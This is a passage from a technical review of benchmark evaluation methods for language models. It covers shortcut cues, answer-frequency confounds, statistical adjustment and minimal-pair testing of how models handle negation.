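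Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the reasoning traces for ARC. In some, the model used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, or inferred the question and answered that. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83 percent of the time if it chose the right option and 9 percent if it chose a wrong one. A trace may not reflect how the model chose, and some questions may have been in its training data, though no guess reproduced the original exactly. Still, a high score without the question doesn't always mean that a test is full of shallow shortcuts.

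Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned this distinction into a tool. Three language models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then judges whether the guess means the same as the original question. BenchMarker flags a shortcut only if the models chose correctly and the guess doesn't match. GPT-5, the best judge, agreed with human labels on 82 percent of the items (a kappa of 0.61). On TruthfulQA, 83 percent of items count as having shortcuts when the only criterion is success without the question, compared with 6 percent under BenchMarker's criteria.

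The 6 percent is hard to reconcile with a decision tree that scores almost 80 percent. BenchMarker records how three strong models could have found an answer, and an item can contain a crude cue even if those models also infer its question. They may also have memorised the question, since BenchMarker found 47 percent of TruthfulQA online. The flagged shortcuts don't seem to inflate ordinary scores much. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, ten models got 73 percent of the flagged items right and 77 percent of the others, and removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking.

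In a negated question such as "Which of these is not a symptom of measles?", three of the options are symptoms and the answer is the one that doesn't belong. A model could infer the whole question, including the "not", from the options alone. BenchMarker wouldn't flag this, but a correct answer would be no evidence that the model had read the "not". This could be another reason why GPT-4o did better on negated questions in the ear, nose and throat exam. Hiding the questions and comparing accuracy on the negated and non-negated ones would test this idea and require one more run.

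In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed 14 models only the answer options for 2,576 medical questions, and the strongest model reconstructed about one question in four. The study can't separate memory from inference in these reconstructions. The models' accuracy held up on questions they couldn't reconstruct, so familiarity with the questions probably doesn't explain their scores.

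When Nananukul and Kejriwal instead hid the options and kept the questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. Hiding the options prevents a model from picking the odd one out, but it doesn't work for every negated question. Without its options, "Which of these is not a symptom?" has countless correct answers.

### When the baseline fails

A partial-input baseline that scores well proves that a cue exists, but a score at chance doesn't rule one out. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by planting artefacts that no such baseline could find. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. With A in the premise, for example, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. A model given only the premise or only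 the hypothesis has to guess, but a model given both can score 100 percent without understanding the text.

Negation could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose writers make questions unanswerable by adding a "not" when the paragraph has none and removing it when the paragraph has one. Half of the questions with "not" might then be unanswerable, and half of those without it, so neither the question nor the paragraph alone would predict whether a question is answerable. A model could still get every item right by checking whether "not" appears in both the question and the paragraph or in neither.

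Feng and colleagues found a milder case in real data. Their hypothesis-only version of BERT got 70.1 percent of SNLI right. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 percent, which means the new version solved 15 percent of the items that the hypothesis-only version had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise noun is "camera". Nobody could infer a contradiction from that noun, but in the most similar training examples the children near cameras were smiling.

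Datasets filtered with these baselines can have the same weakness. SWAG, a test of choosing how a situation continues, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of each item. BERT, a stronger model that saw the full items, soon solved it easily. Feng and colleagues suspect that such filtering makes a dataset just hard enough to fool the classifiers used to build it.

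A dataset can contain a cue that a particular model does not use. Following earlier work by Srikanth and Rudinger, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tests whether inference models rely on such cues. It edits the part of the input that a cue-following model would ignore, so that the correct label changes and the cue stays the same. For the "n't" questions in SQuAD 2.0, a researcher could leave the question unchanged and add its answer to the paragraph. A model that still abstains is probably responding to the "n't".

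## Answer frequency, familiar entities and how to adjust for them

Models tend to be more accurate when the right answer is common, however the question is worded. If negated questions have rarer answers than other questions, a model will do worse on them even if it handles negation perfectly.

Suppose a model gets 85 percent of questions with common answers right and 55 percent of those with rare answers, with or without a "not". Of the plain questions, 80 percent have common answers, but only 30 percent of the negated ones do. The two slices then score

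plain: 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 55 = 79 percent

negated: 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 55 = 64 percent

The gap is 15 points even though negation has no effect. Answer frequency is a confound here because it is correlated with the marker and also affects accuracy. It can even reverse a result. If the model were 5 points better on negated questions of both kinds, it would score 69 percent on the negated slice and still look 10 points worse.

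Gains over a baseline have the same problem. If a new system improves by 2 points on common answers and 8 on rare ones, regardless of wording, it will gain 3.2 points on these plain questions and 6.2 on the negated ones. A knowledge graph might well help most with rare answers, since the language model can already supply the common ones. A system that uses one could therefore seem to have improved at negation when the graph had only supplied more facts.

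### Three kinds of frequency

How often an answer appears in the benchmark's own training set matters for systems that train on it, like QA-GNN and DRAGON. Negated questions often ask for what is left after ruling out the obvious candidate, as the round-brush question does, so fewer training questions are likely to share their answers.

The answer, or the entities named in the question, can also be common in pretraining text. This is most likely to distort comparisons by number of entities. Each extra name gives the model another cue for retrieving the answer, because the two may have appeared together in pretraining text. That could partly explain why RoBERTa did better on questions with more than ten entities.

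Finally, some types of question have few likely answers. A question about a colour has only a dozen or so, while a question about an author has thousands, so a model that always gives the most common answer of the right type will do much better on colours. Questions with conjunctions can also have few possible answers. The question about Discovery Mine and Big Dan Mine names both candidates, so a random guess between them would be right half the time.

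*MedError* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) probably contains a real case of a marker that goes with a common answer. In the study, six language models sorted the mistakes of clinical text-processing programs into 26 classes. Of the 91 linguistic features tested, negation was among those associated with better performance. Liu, Fu and colleagues suggest that negation words help by making it explicit whether something is the case. But "negation" was also one of the three most common classes of mistake, so when a passage contained a negation word, the right label was often "negation", a common label that the word itself suggested.

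### Evidence from earlier models

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for test answers in the training sets of three collections of factual questions. Between 58 and 72 percent of the test questions had an answer that also appeared in training. They then checked 1,000 test questions from each collection by hand and found that 28 to 34 percent repeated a training question in slightly different words. These are some of the scores on one collection, Natural Questions, in percent:

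| System | All questions | Question repeated from training | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads 100 retrieved passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, without passages | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, without passages | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

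BART did no better overall than a program that can only copy. If a marker had happened to be common among questions with new answers, BART would have looked very bad at whatever the marker was supposed to measure.

In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) introduced GQA-OOD, a test based on answer frequency for models that answer questions about images. They defined rarity relative to the question, because red is a common colour for roses but a rare one for violets. They grouped similar questions, kept the groups in which a few answers dominate, and called an answer rare if its count was at most 1.2 times the average count per answer in its group. For example, in a group with 100 questions and four different answers, the average count is 25, so any answer that occurs 30 times or fewer is rare.

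The best model Kervadec and colleagues tested, LXMERT, got 57.7 percent right on common answers and 49.8 percent on rare ones. A model given only the question, without the image, got 34.8 and 24.0 percent. They proposed counting a model as reasoning when it correctly gives a rare answer, and as biased when it gives a common answer where the right one is rare. The second rule is reasonable, but the first is too generous, since a model can name the colour of a blue rose just by recognising it in the image. Their own results suggest that perception matters a great deal, because the accuracy of a model given a perfect list of the objects in each image hardly depended on how rare the answer was. The other models may have guessed common answers mainly when they failed to recognise what was in the image.

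Frequency in pretraining text came next. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B on arithmetic and counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, the public text collection used to train it. They measured

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9 percent of multiplications right, and the gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers was 77.6 points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2 percent and the gap was 16.8 points. Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with 23 and 24, but GPT-J was over 20 points better with 24. The argument is strong for neighbouring numbers, but the full gap is harder to interpret because frequent numbers tend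 to be small or round, and 10 × 18 is easier than 87 × 18 for people too.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both an entity in a factual question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55 percent when there were 10,000. If a question named several entities, the researchers used the count for the one that appeared most often with the answer. An extra entity can therefore raise a question's count but never lower it, which is the simplest form of the retrieval-cue effect.

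Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30 percent of the training text, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Some of that drop may be due to the shorter training, but the result is good evidence that frequency itself matters. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions weren't harder to understand.

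Counting entities in hundreds of gigabytes of text is slow. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced a faster measure of popularity, the monthly page views of an entity's Wikipedia article. Its PopQA dataset has 14,000 questions about entities of widely varying popularity. The GPT-3 model davinci-003 got only 19 percent right on the 4,000 questions about the least popular ones. For questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high regardless of popularity, and the researchers suggest that models were guessing from clues such as the sound of a name. When a question type had few possible answers, as with colours, models also tended to give the most common one, such as "red".

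### How much it matters now

Newer models know far more rare facts but still have trouble recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated storage from recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when shown the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of which asked for it in reverse. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, in percent, on facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the pages:

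| | Popular pages | Obscure pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9 | 83.4 | 12.5 |

The differences may be smaller for the stronger models released since. But a 12.5-point difference on one-step questions is still larger than most of the gaps and gains in the founding papers. Thinking helped more with the obscure facts, which agrees with evidence from Gekhman and colleagues that thinking can help a lot even when a question requires no extra steps.

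Calderon and colleagues asked most of these questions without answer options. When they offered options, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, so recognising an answer seems easier than recalling it. Frequency may therefore matter less in multiple-choice tests like CommonsenseQA.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were. For the 16 models with a standard architecture and a known size, they fitted a formula with only two inputs, the number of parameters P and the number of publications on the topic S:

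quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The formula accounted for 60 percent of the variation in quality, and for 74 to 94 percent within a single family of models. The curve is steepest in the middle, so the topic matters most for a model that gets about half the material right.

Most of these studies concern facts, and frequency may matter less when a model has to work out the answer from the question. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a test of what models infer about unfamiliar entities from connecting words, found no significant correlation between frequency and accuracy. But *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was 21 percent worse at spotting incorrect statements when they concerned unlikely combinations of things. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*,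 changed the words in test items and found that models depend on overlap with pretraining text even in tests of linguistic form, though less than in other tests. So researchers shouldn't assume that frequency has no effect on accuracy when they group questions by a grammatical feature such as negation.

### Stratifying and matching

The simplest remedy is to compare questions with similar answers. The researcher divides the questions into strata, such as common and rare answers, finds the gap between plain and negated questions in each, and averages the gaps:

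adjusted gap = sum over strata of (stratum's share of all questions × gap within it)

In the invented example, both gaps are zero, so the adjusted gap is zero too. For a system trained on the benchmark, the counts should come from its training set, and it's worth defining rarity within each type of answer, as Kervadec and colleagues did.

Dividing questions by answer frequency and type soon makes the strata too small. If GreaseLM's 83 negated questions were split into three frequency bands and two answer types, each stratum would average about 14 questions, and the uncertainty on each score would be larger than any plausible gap in accuracy.

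Matching copes better with several features. For each negated question, the researcher looks for one or more plain questions from the same dataset, in the same format and with an equally common answer of the same type. When there are too many features to match one by one, they can be reduced to a propensity score, which is the probability that a question contains the marker given its other features:

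1. Fit a model that predicts, from everything except the marker and the test results, whether a question contains the marker.
2. Match or group questions with similar predicted probabilities.
3. Check that the matched questions really do have similar answer frequencies, formats and so on.
4. Compare accuracy within the groups and average the differences.

Another option is to keep all the questions and weight them. A marked question with propensity p gets a weight of 1/p, and an unmarked one gets 1/(1 − p), so questions that are unusual for their group count for more. A marked question with a propensity of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, and a few of these can determine the result.

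Both methods need overlap, meaning that each kind of question includes both marked and unmarked examples. If every negated question in a benchmark has the form "Which of these is not...?" with four options, and the plain questions have no options, no comparison can separate the effect of negation from the effect of format. The researcher should report how many marked questions had a suitable match and limit the conclusion to those.

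### Regression and item response models

A regression estimates the effects of several features at once and doesn't need an exact match for every question. The natural form for right-or-wrong answers comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to put candidates and questions on the same scale:

logit P(correct) = model's ability − question's difficulty

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. If ability equals difficulty, the odds are 1 and the model has a 50 percent chance of being right. In a descriptive version, each question simply has its own difficulty, estimated from the answers. An explanatory version also tries to account for the difficulty:

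difficulty = w₁ × negation + w₂ × rare answer + w₃ × extra steps + ... + remainder

The idea of explaining a question's difficulty by its features goes back to the linear logistic test model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer set out in 1973. He treated difficulty as the weighted sum of the mental operations a question requires. If an arithmetic problem takes two multiplications and a subtraction, its difficulty is twice the weight for multiplying plus the weight for subtracting. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that experts choose the features, so the explanation can only be as complete as their list. An analysis that includes negation but leaves out answer frequency is incomplete in this way.

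On the invented scores, a regression with negation as its only feature gives negation a weight of 0.75, so negation appears to cut the odds of a correct answer by more than half. When the regression also includes answer rarity, the weight for a rare answer is 1.53 and the weight for negation is zero.

Fischer's original model did not include the remainder in the formula, so it treated all questions with the same features as equally difficult. If 50 models answer the same 83 negated questions, a regression without a remainder for each question will treat the 4,150 answers as separate pieces of evidence about negation, and its estimate of negation's effect will appear far more precise than it is. The usual solution is to give each question a random effect to account for its unexplained difficulty.

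To find out whether one model has particular trouble with negation, the researcher adds a marker-by-model term:

logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty − d × negation

Each model has its own d, which is how much more negation lowers its score on the logit scale than it lowers the average model's. The founding papers' claims about negation are about this term. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 and model B an ability of 1, on questions with a difficulty of 0.5 without negation and 1.0 with it. If d is zero for both, A falls from 82 to 73 percent and B from 62 to 50. B loses more percentage points, but both models fall by the same amount on the logit scale. If B's d is 0.4, B falls to 40 percent instead of 50, and that extra loss is the evidence of a weakness specific to negation.

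With only one model, the regression can't separate the question's difficulty from the model's weakness. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* makes the same criticism of methods that explain a single model's errors. A researcher should therefore include a range of models, and preferably some human results.

### A regression on 369,837 questions

Watson and colleagues used 369,837 questions to estimate the effects of many features together. Their outcome has three levels (safe, borderline and risky), so they used an ordinal version of the regression above. They fitted it once with only the wording features and once with an added term for each dataset and question format. They also refitted it with one dataset left out at a time, and the main effects kept their direction.

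The added terms matter because the formats differ widely in difficulty. GPT-4o's results were risky for 8 percent of questions that came with a passage containing the answer, 23 percent of multiple-choice questions and 45 percent of open questions with neither a passage nor answer choices. The odds ratio of 1.36 for negation comes from the regression without these terms, so it may partly reflect where the negated questions came from. Watson and colleagues report that negation still raised the risk after they added the terms.

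Their results for length show how a pooled figure can mislead. In the regression that left out format, longer questions had a lower risk, with an odds ratio of 0.81. But the risk rose with length among the open questions, and stayed low and flat among those with a passage. This is probably because their definition of length includes the passage, so the long items were mostly the ones that came with the answer. This may also be why more clauses seemed to lower the risk, since the number of clauses rises closely with length.

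They also calculated propensity scores for each feature from the other features, the dataset and the format. They measured overlap as the share of questions with a propensity between 5 and 95 percent. Where they judged the overlap sufficient, they estimated how many percentage points the feature adds to the chance of a risky result, both by weighting and by comparing questions with similar scores.

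| Feature | Questions with it | Overlap | Effect, by weighting | Effect, by similar scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 65,839 | 81% | +21.2 | +19.9 |
| Complex clause structure | 60,771 | 97% | +10.3 | +8.3 |
| Pronouns or similar references to earlier text | 80,787 | 92% | +5.9 | +7.1 |
| Rare words | 39,242 | 94% | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Named entities | 260,289 | 100% | 0.0 | −0.1 |
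| Negation | 15,930 | 34% | not estimated | not estimated |

Negation therefore has no matched estimate, but the low overlap may be due more to the 5 percent cut-off than to a shortage of comparable questions. Only 4.3 percent of the questions contain a negation. If negations had been added at random, every question would have a propensity of 4.3 percent, which is below the cut-off, and the overlap would be zero even though the two groups were comparable. The five features without an estimate are also the five closest to always present or always absent. With over 350,000 plain questions available, most of the 15,930 negated ones probably have good matches. Matching each negated question to similar plain ones would show whether they do, and would give the effect of negation on the kinds of questions that contain it.

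The study doesn't measure how common the answers are or how well known the entities are. The closest feature is rare words, which covers words like "rhabdomyolysis" but not an obscure person with an ordinary name. This could be why named entities appear to have no effect. Famous names may help GPT-4o and obscure ones may hurt it, and a feature that only records whether a name is present would average the two effects. Over 40 percent of the questions come from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which mostly ask for facts about particular people, places and works, so popularity probably matters for many of them.

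Watson and colleagues also tested only one model, GPT-4o, so the study can't estimate how the effect of each marker varies between models. They treated the features as separate and didn't test combinations such as negation in a complex clause. They describe their results as associations, not causes. Their work is a good template for this kind of analysis, but someone studying negation would need to add answer frequency and more models.

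### What not to adjust for

Adding features to a regression doesn't always improve it. If a feature is part of how the marker makes a question harder, holding it fixed removes some of the effect being measured. Length is the usual example, because a question with two conditions needs more words than a question with one. Comparing questions of equal length therefore means comparing two short conditions with one long one. If the extra condition is what makes the question hard, the adjusted effect will be too small.

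Negated questions may also be harder because they take more steps. To test this, a researcher should first estimate the accuracy gap without adjusting for steps, then see how much it shrinks when steps are included. Adjusting doesn't always shrink an effect. For example, in Basu's study of health records, the effect of hops grew when he adjusted for question type.

It's safer to adjust for how common the answer is overall, and to report its association with the question's other words separately. The "not" in the round-brush question makes the answer "art supply", which is only weakly associated with the other words. If the researcher adjusts for how often the answer appears together with those words, the negated question will be compared with plain questions whose answers are just as weakly associated with their wording. A pattern-matching model fails on those too, so the accuracy gap between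 negated and plain questions disappears and the model seems to have no problem with negation.

A useful rule is to adjust for things settled before anyone added the marker, such as the dataset, format and topic, and to take care with anything the marker may have changed. The researcher should publish the gap before and after each adjustment, so that readers who disagree with one can see how much it changes the gap.

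### When the pretraining data are closed

The companies behind the strongest models don't publish their training text, so outside researchers can't count how often an answer appears in it. They can, however, estimate the frequency in several ways.

Counts from an open collection of text are probably the best substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five such collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections' counts, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others. For GPT-3, whose training text was private, they scaled up the counts from a smaller open collection but warned that these results were less certain.

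Wikipedia page views are easier to obtain than pretraining counts and suit questions about people, places and works. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared page views with counts in open pretraining data for 2,000 entities and found a strong correlation. Word counts are better than page views for CommonsenseQA, where the answers are things like "airplane" and "rabbit warren", because the number of people who look these up has little to do with how often they appear in text.

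The same study had language models pick the more popular of two entities, and their choices agreed more closely with the pretraining counts than with page views. A researcher could therefore use a model to compare how popular the answers are. It should be a different model from the one under test, because a model may rate an entity as obscure when it has learned little about it.

*In Search of the Long-Tail* measures rarity differently, by the probability that a language model assigns to a whole statement. This is risky for studies of markers such as negation, because adding "not" to a sentence changes its probability, and the rarity score would then partly reflect the marker. Scoring the answer on its own avoids this.

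All of these measures are imperfect, and an imperfect measure removes less of the confounding than one might expect. Suppose that in the invented example, the researcher's measure correctly labels 80 percent of the answers as common or rare, and half the questions are negated. Among questions whose answers are labelled common, the model scores 83.2 percent on plain questions and 73.9 percent on negated ones, because more of the negated questions have answers that are actually rare. Among those whose answers are labelled rare, it scores 70.0 and 57.9 percent. The adjusted gap is 10.6 points, so the adjustment removes less than a third of the original 15-point gap, even though answer frequency caused all of it.

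A researcher can estimate how much a rough measure such as page views misses by running the same questions on a model with open training data. *LMEnt* (2025), for example, provides a pretraining collection of 3.6 billion tokens in which 400 million entity mentions are already linked and counted. The researcher can adjust the open model's gap once with the true counts and once with page views. If page views remove only half as much of the gap as the true counts do, they probably leave much of it in the closed model's results too.

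## Asking the same question with and without the marker

Matching and regression compare a negated question with plain questions about other things, and they adjust only for measured differences. Writing the comparison question oneself is often simpler. Two versions of a question form a minimal pair if they differ only in the marker and in whatever the marker changes in the answer. Both versions have the same topic and format and nearly the same wording, so these can't explain why a model gets one right and the other wrong.

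Testing in pairs also takes less data. Detecting a difference between 70 and 80 percent accuracy takes about 290 questions in each of two separate groups. If a model gets exactly one version right in 20 percent of the pairs, about 155 pairs are enough.

When the edit changes the answer, answer frequency can still affect the comparison. Asking the model to judge statements as true or false avoids this, because every pair uses the same two answers.

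### The hand-edited questions in the founding papers

In the QA-GNN paper, Yasunaga and colleagues list seven questions made from two CommonsenseQA questions by adding, removing or moving a negation or by swapping an entity.

| Question, shortened | Correct answer | RoBERTa | QA-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round brush, not used for hair | art supply | hair brush | art supply |
| Round brush, used for hair | hair brush | hair brush | hair brush |
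| Round brush, not used for art | hair brush | hair brush | hair brush |
| Very dry book: you may become what? | bored | bored | bored |
| Very dry book: you may not become what? | interested | bored | interested |
| Book that is not dry: you may become what? | interested | bored | interested |
| Book that is not dry: you may not become what? | bored | bored | interested |

RoBERTa gave the same answer to every question about the brush and the same answer to every question about the book, but still got four of the seven right. Scoring the questions in pairs exposes this. Five pairs in the table differ by a single negation that changes the answer. RoBERTa got exactly one question right in each pair, while QA-GNN got both right in three of the five.

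QA-GNN's only error is on the double negation in the last row, which is part of both failed pairs. A rule that switches answers at any "not" would make the same mistake. The wording may also have contributed to the error, because "you may not become what?" can mean "what might you fail to become?", and someone reading a dry book might fail to become bored.

Yasunaga and colleagues tested DRAGON on variations of a question about where someone would use a chair. DRAGON's attention went to "school" when the question included "and store one", and to "trip" and "beach" when it included "but not store one". In another example, adding that the person doesn't enjoy recordings moved DRAGON's attention from "movie" to "concert" and changed its answer to "concert hall". RoBERTa and GreaseLM struggled with these variations, and the researchers concluded that DRAGON can extrapolate to questions more complex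 than those it was trained on.

Both papers present these pairs as case studies, and the authors chose them. If a system handled only half of all such pairs correctly, someone who tried ten would still find about five good examples. Even if three pairs were drawn at random, the system would get all three right one time in eight.

### Building pairs

A fair test needs many pairs, and rules for making them that the researcher has settled before seeing any model's answers. It also needs two kinds of edit. One adds the marker and changes the answer. The other adds the same marker somewhere harmless, so that the answer stays the same. Here is an invented set for each marker:

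| Marker | Original | Edit that changes the answer | Edit that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Whales are mammals. (true) | Whales are not mammals. (false) | Whales that are not hungry are mammals. (true) |
| Conjunction | Bats can fly. (true) | Bats can fly and lay eggs. (false) | Bats can fly and hear. (true) |
| Hedge | A tossed coin must land heads up. (false) | A tossed coin may land heads up. (true) | A tossed coin, perhaps an old one, must land heads up. (false) |
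| Entity | Lima is the capital of Peru. (true) | Lima is the capital of Peru's neighbour Chile. (false) | Lima, which is north of Santiago, is the capital of Peru. (true) |

Each marker causes its own problems. In English, the answer to both "Is a whale a mammal?" and "Isn't a whale a mammal?" is "yes", so negation is safer in a statement than in a yes/no question. In a longer sentence, the "not" can attach to the wrong verb and change the question, as in "Who didn't teach the man who influenced Mozart?" and "Who taught the man who didn't influence Mozart?"

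If only one option in a multiple-choice question meets the first condition, adding a second condition can rule that option out but can't make another one right. The chair question avoids this problem by keeping two conditions in both versions and reversing the second.

Plain statements are often unclear about how strong a claim they make, which makes hedges hard to add. "Swans are white" could mean all swans or most of them. Swapping "must" for "may", or "always" for "sometimes", changes the claim's strength more clearly than adding a hedge does.

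For entities, it helps to separate the number of names from the number of lookups. In "Who is the mayor of Mozart's birthplace?", replacing "Mozart" with "the composer of *The Magic Flute*" adds a lookup without adding a name or changing the answer. The preface "My friend Anna in Vienna wants to know" adds two names and no lookup, but it might lead a model to wrongly name the mayor of Vienna.

The researcher then has to check the new answers. People who haven't seen the original should answer each edited version, and the pair should stay in the test only if these people agree. Other readers can rate how natural the two versions sound without knowing which was edited. About half of the originals should be false. Otherwise the answer to statements containing "not" will usually be "false", and a model could look good at negation for the same bad reason as the model trained on SQuAD 2.0.

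### Scoring pairs

A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both versions right. This is how four ways of answering would score on true/false statements, in percent, for a model that knows all the facts involved (the guesser doesn't need them):

| How the model answers | Single items, original and changed | Pairs | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the marker | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses its answer whenever the marker appears | 100 | 100 | 0 |
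| Guesses | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Uses the marker correctly | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without the marker can show whether it is ignoring the marker or guessing, which a single answer can't show. A model that simply reverses its answer whenever the question is edited would still pass, so the test also needs edits that leave the correct answer unchanged.

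A pair score also depends on knowledge. A model that gets 60 percent of the originals right can't get more than 60 percent of the pairs right, however well it handles negation. The researcher should therefore report accuracy on the originals, accuracy on the edited versions and the pair score. Where a paper gives only the first two, they still limit what the pair score can be:

original accuracy + edited accuracy − 100 ≤ pair score ≤ the lower of the two accuracies

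Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, found a system that almost completely ignores negation. A typed decision model takes an input and a question and returns a probability for each of a few options. It writes no text, so it takes little compute to do jobs such as routing support tickets. The researchers put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions from seven tasks, which reversed every correct answer. The accuracy of LAYA-TD, a model with 421 million parameters, fell from 64 to 36 percent. The two figures add up to 100, as they would if the model gave the same answer both times. Telling the model to pay attention to the negation made no difference.

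Their figures also imply a pair score. If a model gives the same "yes" or "no" to both versions, exactly one of those answers is right. Therefore

original accuracy + negated accuracy = share of pairs with the same answer + 2 × pair score

| Model | Original | Negated | Same answer both times | Implied pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 64.2 | 35.8 | 98.3 | 0.9 |
| VON, another typed decision model | 73.8 | 26.3 | 97.1 | 1.5 |
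| Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model | 69.2 | 27.8 | 79.7 | 8.6 |

LAYA-TD averages 50 percent on single items but answers both questions correctly in under 1 percent of the pairs. VON has more factual knowledge, so it does better on the original questions and worse on the negated ones. Qwen changed its answer in about a fifth of the pairs, but more often from one wrong answer to another (11.6 percent of all pairs) than from right to right. Negation reverses the correct answer, so a model that starts with the wrong answer and changes it is wrong again. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model understood the negation. All of these models are tiny compared with frontier language models, so the result mainly shows what a complete failure looks like in the data.

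### CondaQA

Researchers first applied pair scoring to negation on a large scale in 2022, with *CONDAQA*. Its questions stay fixed while the passage changes. Crowdworkers chose a Wikipedia passage that contained a negation and rewrote it in three ways:

1. A paraphrase edit says the same thing in other words, for example "rare" for "uncommon".
2. A scope edit keeps a negation but changes what it covers. In a passage about the 2020 pandemic, a ban on selling and transporting alcohol became a ban on selling it alone.
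3. An affirmative edit removes the negation, so that the event happened after all.

The workers then wrote questions about what the negated statement implies and answered them for all four passages. The scope edits changed the answers to 71 percent of the questions and the affirmative edits changed the answers to 78 percent, so the set also includes many edits that should make no difference. For the development and test sets, five other people answered every question, and the researchers mostly kept those on which at least four agreed. A classifier trained to identify the kind of edit from the passage alone did little better than chance, so the edits left few obvious traces.

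Group consistency is the share of questions that a model gets right for all four passages.

| Answered by | Accuracy | Group consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 47.8 | 1.4 |
| Model that sees only the question | 52.3 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3, with worked examples | 52.4 | 5.2 |
| InstructGPT, with worked examples and written reasoning | 66.3 | 27.3 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, trained on the dataset | 73.3 | 42.2 |
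| People | 91.9 | 81.6 |

The best model is 19 points behind people in accuracy and 39 behind in consistency. The consistency gap is larger partly because consistency requires four right answers instead of one. If errors were independent, 73.3 percent accuracy would give 0.733⁴, or 29 percent, consistency. UnifiedQA does better than this, presumably because some questions are easy in every version. GPT-3 does slightly worse than it would with independent errors (5.2 percent against 7.5), as expected for a model that tends to repeat an answer regardless of the passage.

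A more direct measure uses only the questions that UnifiedQA answered correctly for the original passage. On these, the model was right 91 percent of the time when a scope edit left the answer unchanged, but only 63 percent of the time when the edit changed the answer. These models are long obsolete, but the comparison is easy to repeat on a new one.

### A benchmark of 105,048 pairs

In October 2026, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* extended the approach to 105,048 pairs and much newer models. The researchers took questions and unfinished sentences from six benchmarks covering facts, logic puzzles and images. A parser found each one's main verb, and fixed rules inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?"

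GPT-5.6 Luna then checked the 126,756 candidates and rejected 17 percent, nearly always because the negation didn't simply reverse the original question. Most of these contained "never", which adds a claim about time. For example, a city that is not the capital today may once have been. Three of the authors checked 240 examples, and their majority agreed with the model 85 percent of the time on whether the negation simply reversed the question.

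Negated questions of this sort have too many right answers to list, so the researchers couldn't mark them against a key. Instead, they took the questions a model had answered correctly without the negation and measured how often its answer changed when they added it. They also measured how many of the changed answers were at least the right kind of thing, such as a city.

| Model | Originals right | Answer changed under negation | Changed answer of the right kind |
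|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (text questions only) | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |

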